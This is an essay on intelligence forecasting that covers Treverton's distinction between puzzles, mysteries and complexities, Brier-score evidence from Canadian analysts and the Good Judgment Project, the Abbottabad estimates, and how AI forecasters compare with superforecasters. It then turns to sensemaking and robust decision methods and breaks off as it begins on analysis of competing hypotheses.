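A 5 percent chance of an invasion may be worth preparing for, but someone first has to judge whether the chance is 5 percent or 0.5 percent. In July 2023 that meant estimating what Hamas's leaders would decide and how well their fighters would carry it out. Treverton's strict view of mysteries seems to leave no room for such a number. In a passage of his Smithsonian essay reprinted on the website Farnam Street, he writes that a mystery "can only be framed", partly by looking at how its main factors have combined before.

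He could mean that nobody can say now how a mystery will turn out. That is true by definition, and giving a probability does not contradict it, since "60 percent" doesn't settle whether Hamas will attack. Or he could mean that a number would add nothing once an analyst has described the factors and possible outcomes. This is a claim about what people can do, and researchers have tested it on hundreds of thousands of forecasts.

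The claim that a mystery cannot be given a probability looks doubtful even before it is tested, because anyone who has a sense of how the factors interacted in the past will think some outcomes more likely than others. By 2007 the National Intelligence Council was printing a scale of seven phrases in its estimates, from "remote" to "almost certainly", but it did not attach numbers to them. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) quotes the Council's explanation that numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend".

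### Scoring a forecast

A single forecast is hard to judge. If an analyst gives a candidate a 70 percent chance of winning and the candidate loses, the analyst may have judged badly, or the estimate may have been sound and the less likely outcome happened. With several hundred forecasts, a researcher can measure two separate qualities.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated analyst calls events 70 percent likely, about 70 percent of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. If 40 percent of the events on a list eventually happen, someone who answers "40 percent" every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling which events are more likely. If numbers added nothing to a well-framed mystery, no forecaster could reliably do better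 than someone who gives the same answer every time.

The Brier score measures both qualities at once. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Friedman and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives a 60 percent chance that Bashar al-Assad will fall from power in Syria by the end of 2017:

If he falls: (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16

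If he stays: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36

Assad stayed, so the forecast scores 0.36. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering "50 percent" every time scores 0.25.

The Brier score also gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate. If she believes an event is 60 percent likely and says so, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she says 90 percent to sound decisive, her expected score worsens to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33.

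### Canadian intelligence forecasts

Intelligence agencies seldom keep such scores, but one office in Ottawa left records from which they could be calculated. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined the reports that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote on the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts put a number from 0 to 10 beside each forecast in the internal versions, then removed the numbers before the reports went to officials. One forecast was a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

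Two experts from outside the division then checked what had happened. This produced 1,514 forecasts with clear outcomes, looking up to about a year ahead. The average Brier score was 0.074, which Mandel and Barnes broke into three parts:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

Someone who gave the overall frequency of events every time would have had an error score of 0.240. The analysts' discrimination reduced that error by 0.182, or 76 percent, while their imperfect calibration added 0.016. The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases.

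The forecasters' main fault was underconfidence. Events they thought likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes found that they could reduce the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6 by moving every forecast closer to certainty, for example by changing 7.5 out of 10 to 9. This improves the average score, but it also turns 9 out of 10 into a certainty, and a minister deciding whether to evacuate an embassy would be better off with the original number.

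The analysts may have done well because their questions were easy. They chose what to forecast, and someone who always predicts no war in the next six months will usually be right. Mandel and Barnes had experts rate the difficulty of each forecast, and the analysts discriminated somewhat less well on the harder ones, but still very well. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, 2,013 of which used words that the researchers could convert into numbers. It found that the forecasts in the reports' key judgements were as good as the rest. This only partly addresses the concern, because important questions can also be easy.

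The exclusions are less of a worry. About a fifth of the numbered forecasts had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had worded them loosely. When Mandel and Barnes scored those with partial credit, the average rose only to 0.090. Other forecasts had no number because they said only that something "could" or "might" happen. When they treated each of those as a 50 percent forecast, the average was 0.097.

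### The Good Judgment Project

In the American forecasting tournaments of 2011 to 2015, the competitors did not choose the questions. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes how IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, paid five university groups to compete at predicting hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea or changes in the gap between Spanish and German bond yields. The group with the best Brier scores won.

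The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Mellers helped to lead, won with volunteers. It randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, and gave some an hour of online training on topics such as base rates. At the end of each year it named the top 2 percent "superforecasters". If their success had been luck, they should have fallen back towards the average the following year, but they generally did not.

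*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers the first two years, in which 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events. Their skill was surprisingly consistent over time. The more accurate forecasters tended to be more intelligent, better informed about politics and more open-minded. Training and teamwork also improved accuracy.

Friedman and colleagues analysed all four years, using only yes-or-no questions and people who had made at least 25 forecasts in a year. That left 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed. Untrained people working alone had a mean Brier score of 0.189, trained teams 0.136 and superforecasters 0.093.

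All three groups beat the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying "50 percent", though the untrained forecasters did not beat it by much. Some of this skill may have come from solving the puzzles inside the questions. For example, whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a certain date depended partly on whether the device and the site were ready, which was already a fact. But the forecasters also had to judge what Kim would decide, and the questions were in the form that an official would ask. The strong reading of "can only be framed" is wrong for questions of this kind and range.

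### Words, bins and exact numbers

Forecasters may not be able to tell 60 percent from 70. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a standard textbook on intelligence, asks how the two could differ, other than in conviction. Friedman and colleagues addressed this question by making the tournament forecasts vaguer. They sorted the forecasts into a few bins, replaced each one with the midpoint of its bin, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

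Dividing the probability scale into three bins imitates the practice of an agency that reports only low, moderate or high confidence, so a forecast of 95 percent becomes 83 percent. Using two bins imitates phrases such as "we judge", which convey only that the analyst thinks something is probably true.

| Forecasters | Median Brier score | Loss with seven official phrases | Loss with three confidence levels | Loss with "we judge" |
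|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.162 | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained teams | 0.100 | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.032 | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Lowenthal is nearly right about 60 and 70 percent. Both fall under "likely" in the current official vocabulary, and using that vocabulary would have made the typical forecast only slightly less accurate. Coarser language reduces accuracy much more, and the October 2002 estimate on Iraq used it heavily.

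The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their scores were so close to zero. A forecast of 2 percent for something that does not happen scores 0.0004, and rounding the forecast to 25 percent raises the score to 0.0625. However, Friedman and colleagues report that precision also helped with forecasts that were not close to 0 or 100 percent.

Their rounding method probably understates the harm done by stating probabilities in words, since it assumes that every reader knows which range each phrase stands for. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30 percent, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were good, a larger error than rounding 30 percent would have caused, and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion.

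### The chance that bin Laden was in the compound

Puzzles need probabilities too, because officials often have to act before anyone has found the answer. In the spring of 2011, bin Laden either was or was not living in the compound in Abbottabad. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the estimates that President Obama heard. The leader of the CIA team searching for bin Laden said 95 percent. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official who was cautious because of the mistake over Iraq, said 60 percent. Most people said about 80 percent, and some said as low as 40 or 30 percent. The lowest figure came from a "red team" told to question the evidence.

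Obama complained that the differing estimates gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". Friedman and Zeckhauser think his advisers should have combined the numbers for him. If 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent are equally credible, the right figure is their average, 69 percent. Because the red team's members were arguing a case, their estimate deserves less weight, which raises the average.

They apply the same reasoning to the doubts of a single analyst. American operatives had found the compound by following a man who had once been bin Laden's courier, and who had told someone by telephone that he was "with the same people as before". Suppose that bin Laden's presence is 80 percent likely if this meant al-Qaeda and 40 percent likely if the analyst has misunderstood it. If she finds the first reading twice as credible as the second, her probability is

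(2/3 × 0.80) + (1/3 × 0.40) ≈ 0.67

An analyst may prefer to report "between 40 and 80 percent", but an official who has to decide today can only act on some point within that range.

Averaging works only if everyone has seen the same evidence, as the advisers in this case more or less had. Friedman and Zeckhauser warn against it otherwise, giving the example of two analysts who both initially think a war is 5 percent likely. One learns that the country is secretly importing arms and raises her estimate to 30 percent, while the other learns of large air force exercises and raises his to 40. The average is 35 percent, but an analyst who knew both facts should give a higher estimate than either. If the two facts are independent, Bayes' rule gives about 84 percent.

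A president can't tell from a point estimate whether to wait for more information. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts also state an estimate's "responsiveness", or how far it might move within a certain time. Suppose there is a 70 percent probability that bin Laden is in the Abbottabad compound. In one of their scenarios, the agencies have run out of ways to learn more, and in a month the figure will be 60, 70 or 80. In another, there is a 35 percent chance of learning within the month that he is definitely there, a 15 percent chance of learning that he is not, and a 50 percent chance of learning nothing. Waiting makes much more sense in the second scenario, though each extra day also gives bin Laden another chance to notice the surveillance.

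An estimate's responsiveness, meaning how much new information could change it before a decision is due, is more useful to a decision maker than the label "puzzle" or "mystery". Whether Osama bin Laden was living in the Abbottabad compound was a puzzle, but by April 2011 the agencies may have had few ways left to solve it. Decision makers have to treat an estimate that no one can improve in time much like an estimate of a mystery.

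### Kay and King's objection

John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same meeting. Their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) argues that probabilities should be used where a known and stable process produces the outcomes, as with dice or life insurance. Whether one man was living in one house was a one-off question with no such process behind it. In their view, "80 percent" therefore expressed only how sure the speaker felt. A president who takes it as a measurement of the facts will think he knows more than he does. He would do better to admit that he does not know, ask what is going on, and look for a plan that would be acceptable whether or not the man was there.

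After hearing the estimates, Obama said, "This is 50-50", and compared the decision to the flip of a coin. Friedman and Zeckhauser take this as his estimate and criticise it for giving too much weight to the lowest numbers. Kay and King reply in *The Point Of Probabilities*, on Kay's website, that he was recognising that he had to decide without knowing, not giving an estimate. They cite his later complaint about "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

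Obama's words support both readings. A week after the raid, he told *60 Minutes* that it had been "a 55-45 situation", which sounds like an estimate. But in his next sentence, according to the transcript from WUSF, a Florida public radio station, he said that they "could not say definitively that bin Laden was there". Psychologists have found that people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea, so Obama may not have distinguished between estimating the odds and not knowing them.

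Friedman and Zeckhauser agree with Kay and King that Morell's 60 percent was not *the* probability that bin Laden was there, only an accurate report of what Morell believed. But they argue that anyone who has to choose has such beliefs. Suppose someone is offered a choice between two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if a certain foreign leader falls by the end of the year, and the second if she draws a red marble from an urn in which 30 of the 100 marbles are red. If she prefers the urn, she thinks the leader's fall is at most 30 percent likely. An experimenter could change the number of red marbles until she no longer cares which bet she gets, and so find her probability even if she had insisted that she did not have one.

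A defender of Kay and King can answer that making people choose between bets doesn't show that they have a probability in mind. Many people also prefer an urn whose contents they know to one whose contents they don't, whichever colour wins the prize, and no single probability can explain that. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this preference irrational, but Kay and King could call it sensible caution.

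Friedman's later book chapter, *Subjective Probability and International Politics*, makes a different argument. It concedes that someone can consistently believe that subjective probabilities are meaningless, but argues that this belief has implications no foreign policy analyst could accept. One such implication is that if the estimates about Abbottabad meant nothing, Obama had no more reason to raid that compound than any other large house in Pakistan.

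The forecasting studies are a better answer to Kay and King than either of these arguments. Nearly every question in them was about a unique event with no stable process behind it, yet the forecasters' probabilities matched what happened far better than chance. Hundreds of such forecasts taken together can be off by a few percentage points, even though a single one cannot.

This evidence doesn't cover the CIA officers in the room, however. Nobody had scored their earlier estimates, so Obama could not tell whether things the team leader called 95 percent certain turned out true 95 percent of the time or only 60 percent. The Good Judgment Project asked only about future events. Friedman and colleagues expect people to do better on present facts, because forecasters have to allow for changes as well as poor evidence, but they had no data on this. There is therefore stronger evidence that people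 can put good numbers on mysteries than on secrets.

The difference between 50 and 69 percent could also matter. Leaving aside the risk that the raid goes wrong, a president who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that bin Laden is in the house should order the raid only if finding him would do more good than raiding the wrong house would do harm. At 69 percent, he could order it even if the harm were twice as great as the good. Kay and King are right that he needed a plan for an empty house in either case.

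### What the tournaments leave out

Tournament forecasts had to be about outcomes that could be checked later, which excludes much of what officials ask about. For example, officials may reasonably ask whether a government is becoming more hostile, but two experts could still disagree about the answer years later. Analysts can split that question into smaller ones about troops, trade and ambassadors, but someone then has to decide how much each one matters.

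The tournament questions also had short horizons. Good Judgment's forecasts, at 76 days on average, cannot show how well anyone would do over several years, and the Canadian forecasts reached only about one year ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a longer period. The institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022, and by mid-2025 it could score them on 38 questions. The two groups were equally accurate overall. This result helps in deciding whom to ask, but it does not show that either group forecast well.

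Forecasts of rare disasters are harder still to test. One agency might put each of a hundred unrelated threats at 1 in 100 for the coming year, and another might put each at 1 in 1,000. If none occurs, both agencies get almost perfect Brier scores. The chance that none occurs is 37 percent if the first agency is right and 90 percent if the second is, so a year without disasters is only weak evidence for the second. The tenfold difference would matter a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on defences. Friedman and Zeckhauser complain that the word "remote" hides such differences, since it could mean one in ten or one in a million. With numbers, a reader could at least see that the agencies disagree.

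Finally, tournament forecasters get their questions from someone else. In the summer of 2001, part of the difficulty was that few people were asking how likely hijackers were to fly airliners into buildings. Framing, as Treverton describes it, produces such questions, so it has to come before anyone can assign a probability.

### AI forecasters

Dstl said in its 2023 guide to working with AI that machines can help solve puzzles but mysteries need people, and the website Mind Matters made a similar claim in 2025. The division seemed natural at the time because software can search more documents and images than any team of analysts, while judging what a leader will do appears to need experience of people.

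Metaculus, a forecasting website, has tested something close to this since 2024. It gives the same questions to automated forecasters, known as bots, and to a team of ten professionals with strong records, whose forecasts the bots cannot see. Metaculus describes the round that ran from January to April 2026, in which the two teams shared 99 questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. In the comparison, zero means that the teams did equally well and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

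| Round | Score of the top ten bots against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Individual professionals still have a slight advantage over the bots, but the number who beat every bot fell from nine in the spring round to four in the summer round.

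The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. In July 2026 its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the institute could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets. These questions are more interesting than the benchmark's others, which cover subjects such as share prices and economic statistics, because they often concern unusual political events.

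Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to questions those forecasters never saw. Good Judgment has an obvious interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute concedes the point and planned a new round of human predictions for autumn 2026.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) objects that forecasters on ForecastBench's market questions receive the current market price and can do well by copying it. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and after a correction for that many tests, none had beaten the price. Since this includes the superforecasters, it doesn't undermine the finding that machines have caught up with them, but it does suggest that the market scores are poor evidence of original insight in either group.

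The Metaculus results support the same conclusion and do not depend on predictions from 2024. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his claim, made a year earlier, that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on political questions. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the leaderboard he reproduces is public. On August 20 a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

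Neither people nor AI systems can "solve" a mystery in the sense of settling it in advance. But if solving it means giving odds that are good enough to act on, AI systems now do this about as well as the best human forecasters on short-range questions, at least on subjects other than AI. Both have done badly at forecasting AI itself.

The bots' methods also make framing part of forecasting. Metaculus instructs its own bots to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes" before they give a probability. Treverton asks analysts for a fuller version of this, without the probability. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on each, and combines the forecasts of several models.

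AI forecasting appeals to analysts mostly because it costs less. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An office that could get similar odds within minutes could follow several hundred small questions about a country and investigate those whose odds changed. But the office should be careful about how the system reaches its odds. Metaculus reminds the bots in its instructions that good forecasters favour the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". That advice helps in a tournament, but a forecaster who followed it would have been right about Gaza on almost every day before October 7, 2023, and would probably have missed the attack that day.

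Officials also need conditional forecasts, such as whether a leader will attack if they threaten him. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested these around late 2025 and found AI systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems had improved but were still behind superforecasters.

Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can mislead an official who wants to know what effect a threat would have. Governments tend to issue threats when an attack already looks likely, so attacks may follow threats more often than they follow silence, even if each threat makes an attack less likely. Nobody can rerun a real crisis with a different decision, so the institute's researchers are using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on to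 see what difference it makes.

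## Complexities and the methods for questions without an answer

Forecasting tournaments need questions with a short list of possible outcomes, and some mysteries have no such list. In 2004, ten years after Treverton's first article on puzzles and mysteries, Fishbein and Treverton gave these a third name, "complexities". Treverton kept the word in his 2009 book on intelligence and terrorism, where he also called them "mysteries-plus". A complexity is a question about the future in which many small actors keep adapting to events and to one another, and the analyst cannot tell from history or theory what to expect.

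### Mysteries without a shape

Treverton's foreword to Moore's *Sensemaking* opens with young analysts at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite and aerial pictures. During the Cold War, their predecessors knew what they were looking for. If they found one Soviet T-72 tank, they expected more nearby. The young analysts, who were supporting operations in Iraq and Afghanistan, looked for activities instead of objects and told Treverton they did not know in advance which activities mattered.

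Treverton writes that even when the United States failed to solve a puzzle about Soviet missiles, it knew where to look, because it understood how countries build missiles and how the Soviets had done it before. The mystery that remained "came with some shape". Terrorist groups, by contrast, form and re-form, and they may combine in ways that nobody has seen. An analyst can list several outcomes of an ordinary mystery and rank them by likelihood, but Treverton thinks she cannot do this with a complexity.

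Fishbein and Treverton describe two mechanisms that make such questions hard. First, a warning can change what it warns about. If a group planning to attack an airport sees new guards there, it may choose another target, so a correct prediction becomes "self-negating". Second, trouble can spread quickly through tightly linked networks, as in 1997, when a fairly small crisis over Thailand's currency set off withdrawals of money across much of Asia.

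Terrorism prompted the new category, but the 2004 paper also includes insurgencies, crisis diplomacy and failed states in it. By contrast, some organised crime syndicates are as stable as states even though they operate across borders.

### Snowden, Omand and wicked problems

Treverton borrowed the word "complexity" from Dave Snowden, a Welsh management consultant. Snowden's Cynefin framework sorts situations by how well people can see the connection between cause and effect. In the version Treverton used, a known problem has a standard solution, and experts can solve a knowable one through analysis. In a complex problem, many causes interact in ways that do not repeat. In a chaotic one, nobody can see any connection between cause and effect, and a leader has to act first to restore some order.

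Fishbein and Treverton compare known problems to puzzles and knowable ones to mysteries, but the match is poor. Osama bin Laden's hiding place was a puzzle, but no standard procedure would find him. Spoor (2025), in *Intelligence for a complex environment*, a doctoral thesis on NATO, gives landing a robot on Mars as an example of a task that is complicated but not complex. The landing lies in the future, yet engineers can plan it with some confidence because Mars does not react to them. Cynefin sorts problems by how well people understand their causes, while the older distinction between puzzles and mysteries depends on whether an answer exists. Treverton added one Cynefin category to the older distinction, so it was never likely to fit neatly.

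Three different labels can be right for the September 11 attacks, because each applies to a different question. Conversational Leadership's *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making*, a summary of an article that Snowden co-wrote, puts the events of that day in the chaotic category, which applies to what a mayor should do an hour after the planes hit. Treverton treats terrorist groups as complexities, a label that applies to what such groups might try in five years. The hijackers' plan was a puzzle, because the nineteen men had already decided what to do.

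David Omand, a former director of the British signals agency GCHQ and the government's first security and intelligence coordinator, uses "complexity" in a different sense. In *Reflections on Secret Intelligence*, Omand (2005) used only two categories, secrets and mysteries, and credited both to R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran British scientific intelligence in the Second World War. *Securing the State* (Omand, 2012), a lecture that shares its title with his book, dates the distinction to the war, which would make it about fifty years older than Gates's testimony to the Senate.

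In the lecture, Omand asks whether China would threaten force to stop Japan from nationalising some disputed islands. The answer depends on how each government expects the other, the United States and Europe to react, so it depends partly on the policy of the minister who asked. Omand says this interaction "introduces complexity" to the old distinction. His actors are a handful of governments with a long history of antagonism, so Treverton would probably call the dispute an ordinary mystery. Omand's point still matters because a minister in this position needs a conditional forecast for each choice.

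Treverton notes that complexities are sometimes called "wicked problems", a term that Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, two professors at Berkeley, introduced to planners in 1973. Unlike a tame problem, such as an equation or a chess problem, a wicked problem such as street crime has no clear goal or test of success, because people who disagree about its causes also disagree about what would count as solving it.

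A wicked problem is different from one that is hard to predict. Everyone might agree on what it would mean for a government to fall without knowing whether it will. Engineers might also predict exactly how a motorway would change a city while the residents still disagreed about whether to build it. According to Spoor, Moore groups wicked problems with mysteries, whereas Treverton compares them to complexities. Neither is quite right, since a wicked problem is about what to do, while puzzles, mysteries and complexities are about what is true or what will happen.

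### A difference of degree

If the test is whether an answer exists now, a complexity is a mystery. The past helps less with a complexity than with other mysteries, but the difference is one of degree. Spoor describes a proposal by Christiaan Menkveld to gauge the complexity of an intelligence problem from the number of actors involved and the number of interactions between them. Five actors make 10 possible pairs, and fifty make 1,225. The second problem is much harder, but there is no threshold above which a mystery becomes a different kind of problem.

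A problem may also seem "without history" because the analyst has not read about earlier cases. Dozens of states have fallen into civil war or lost their governments since the 1950s. In 2010 the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded group of academics, published a model with only four factors: the type of government, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and official discrimination against minorities. Two years in advance, it distinguished countries headed for a crisis from stable ones with more than 80 percent accuracy.

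That figure sounds better than it is. Suppose that there are 150 countries, that three of them fall into crisis in a given year, and that the model is right 80 percent of the time about both groups. It will flag about 2.4 of the three and about 29 of the 147 stable countries, so the chance that a flagged country is really heading for a crisis is

2.4 / (2.4 + 29.4) ≈ 0.08

or 8 percent. That is still four times the average risk of 2 percent, and a reasonable place to start on a question that the 2004 paper had grouped with the shapeless ones.

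The details remain much harder to predict. No model of that kind can show which militias will form after a government falls, or whose side they will take. In practice, an analyst can draw the line by asking whether anyone has beaten the base rate on similar questions. If someone has, she should give a probability. Otherwise, she should distrust every number she hears, including her own. On this view, "complexity" describes the present state of forecasting, and some questions will stop being complexities as methods improve.

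A difference of degree can still justify a different method, just as a doctor treats a high fever differently from a slight one. Treverton pairs each kind of question with a kind of answer in a table that Spoor reproduces. Here it is with a fragile state as the example:

| Kind | Question | What the analyst offers |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | Did the government pay its soldiers this month? | The answer |
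| Mystery | Will the government fall within a year? | A best forecast, perhaps with scenarios |
| Complexity | Which armed groups will form if it falls, and how will they line up? | "Sensemaking", perhaps in conversation with policymakers |

Treverton put a question mark after "sensemaking" and wrote in the foreword that the task of working out how to do it "mostly lies before us".

### Framing the fall of a government

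A hypothetical country has an ageing president, an almost empty treasury, rebels in the north and a neighbour that sometimes arms them. The four-factor model has flagged it, so an analyst starts with an 8 percent chance that the government will fall within a year.

She begins by naming the factors that matter most, the step Treverton described in Smithsonian magazine. She chooses two, whether the soldiers get paid and whether the neighbour arms the rebels. Each can go either way, so she writes a short story about each of the four combinations. In the worst, garrison towns in the north change hands without a shot because nobody in them has been paid since March. Scenarios like these are meant to help officials imagine how an outcome could happen.

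Then she gives a best estimate. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that army pay will stop. If it does, she puts the chance that the government falls at 50 percent, and if it does not, at 7 percent:

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.07 ≈ 0.20

Her 20 percent is well above the model's 8 because the model knows nothing about the treasury.

Next she varies her assumptions. If the chance that pay stops is 60 percent instead of 30, the overall figure rises to 33 percent. If she keeps that chance at 30 percent but raises the 7 percent to 10, the overall figure reaches only 22 percent. Her estimate is much more sensitive to the first assumption, so the agency should find out how much money the treasury has left. That question is a puzzle within the larger mystery, and someone may be able to answer it.

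Finally, she lists signs that would show which path the country is taking. One is that senior officers send their families abroad. She expects to see this by June with probability 0.6 if the government is going to fall and 0.1 if it is not. Her starting odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. If the families leave, the odds become

0.25 × (0.6 / 0.1) = 1.5

which is a probability of 60 percent. If they stay, the odds become

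0.25 × (0.4 / 0.9) ≈ 0.11

or 10 percent. A good sign is informative when it fails to appear as well as when it appears.

### Sensemaking and small experiments

Intelligence analysts have followed Sherman Kent's tradition of taking a question apart. Sensemaking, a term Treverton takes from the psychologist Karl Weick, also involves putting things together. A group keeps a shared account of what is going on and revises it as events occur. Fishbein and Treverton explain that the group compares each new event with patterns it knows and, if none fits, makes up a story that would account for the event. They want teams that mix cautious veterans with adventurous newcomers to do this aloud and continually, and to set aside regular time to discuss how everyone might be wrong.

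Stories matter because people find it hard to take in new information without them. But Treverton (2023), in *Dimensions of Future Intelligence*, warns that people can keep believing a story after it stops being true. For years, experts believed that Ebola would flare up in isolated places and burn out before it could spread, because it killed so quickly. This stopped being true when the African countryside became better connected to the cities.

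In the fragile state, the group might include analysts, diplomats and aid officials who meet every Monday. One week they learn that a northern militia, which has fought the army for years, has started guarding government grain convoys. An analyst suggests that the militia has made a deal with the president. A diplomat thinks it is taking a cut and will change sides when the grain runs out. An aid official who knows some of the drivers says that the grain belongs to the militia leader's cousin. Each explanation gives the group something different to look for by next Monday, and the group may find that it has been wrong about whether the rebellion is political, tribal or mainly about money. Fingar (2011), in *Analysis in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, lists such questions among those that became more common after the Cold War, and adds that making officials rethink their assumptions may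 do more good than answering their questions.

Officials also belong in the room because they know what their own government is about to do. American practice has kept analysts at some distance from policymakers, partly for fear that they would start to say what policymakers want to hear. Britain is more relaxed about this, and in its Joint Intelligence Committee, intelligence chiefs and senior policy officials spend an afternoon each week agreeing on judgements. Omand (2009), in *The National Security Strategy*, argues that the habit has built up unusual trust between them, and in his 2005 lecture he pointed out that Lord Butler's inquiry looked for contamination between policy and assessment in the committee and found none. But discussion does not protect a group from a story that all its members already believe, and the same committee was wrong about Iraq's weapons.

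*A Leader's Framework for Decision Making* (Snowden and Boone, 2007) recommends a more active method for complex situations, in which leaders probe first, then sense, then respond. They run small experiments that can safely fail, see what happens, and build on whatever works. The Government of Canada's *Leading in Uncertainty*, a guide for managers, teaches the same sequence.

A donor worried about the fragile state might pay the soldiers in one province directly, by mobile phone, to see whether fewer of them desert. When Afghanistan tried paying some of its police this way in 2009, a number of them thought they had received a raise, because their commanders had been skimming their wages. The trial solved a puzzle nobody had planned to investigate. A probe is therefore also a form of collection, because it can uncover facts that people were hiding.

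Rittel and Webber would object that nobody can experiment safely on a wicked problem, since they held that every attempt has consequences that cannot be undone. They have a point here, because commanders who lose their cut of the wages may start the mutiny that the donor fears. The result may not scale up either. The army might tolerate direct payment in one province but revolt if the whole country adopted it. Probing suits the parts of a question where a failure would be minor and local, which the fall of a government rarely is.

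### Choosing when the odds are in dispute

Suppose a second, equally experienced analyst puts the chance that the government falls at 40 percent. The two could average their numbers, but they may disagree because they have different theories of how armies collapse, and the donor has to decide before they can settle which theory is right.

Robust decision making starts from the choices instead. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed it for problems in which experts cannot agree on the odds. Planners look for a choice that does tolerably well across many possible futures, then search for the conditions that would make it fail. Water agencies in the American West have used it to plan for droughts. A full study runs a computer model thousands of times under different assumptions, but the idea works on a small scale. In this table, the invented numbers are costs to the donor in billions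 of dollars:

| Choice | Government survives | North breaks away | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Arm the president | 2 | 15 | 45 |
| Pay soldiers directly and store food at the border | 5 | 16 | 26 |

The regret of a choice is how much worse its result is than that of the best choice in the same future. Arming the president has no regret in the first two futures but a regret of 25 if the government falls, because the weapons end up with the militias. Withdrawing has a regret of 8 if the government survives. Paying the soldiers is never the best choice, but its regrets in the three futures are only 3, 1 and 6.

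The same table shows whether the analysts' disagreement matters. Leave out the future in which the north breaks away, and let p be the chance that the government falls. The expected costs are

Withdraw: 10 + 10p

Arm the president: 2 + 43p

Pay the soldiers: 5 + 21p

Paying the soldiers is the cheapest option when p is between about 14 and 45 percent. One analyst estimates p at 20 percent and the other at 40, so both would recommend paying and they don't need to resolve their disagreement. If a third analyst estimated 5 percent, which is outside that range, it would be worth finding out why.

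Kay and King wanted President Obama to look for a plan that would be acceptable whether or not bin Laden was in the compound, and this is a way to find one. It still relies on judgements about probability, because someone chose the three futures in the table. Adding a fourth in which the neighbour invades might change the ranking, and anyone who leaves it out as too far-fetched has made an unrecorded judgement about its probability.

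Omand, who helped to develop Britain's national risk matrix, admits in the 2012 lecture that it missed both a crash caused by bankers and volcanic ash that disrupted aviation. His remedy, which he calls strategic notice, is to name developments that would cause trouble, without claiming to know whether or when they will occur, so that the government can commission research and prepare. He also thinks that governments sometimes need to plan for the worst case even when analysts consider it unlikely. For example, stockpiling smallpox vaccine makes a smallpox attack hardly worth attempting, however likely it was before. That decision is easy because vaccine is cheap compared with an epidemic, but few precautions against the fall of a government cost so little relative to the harm they would prevent.

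### How well the methods have done in tests

Intelligence agencies adopted most of these methods before anyone had tested them. The best-studied is analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA's Richards Heuer devised to stop analysts from collecting support for their favourite idea. The analyst writes the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side. She marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it.

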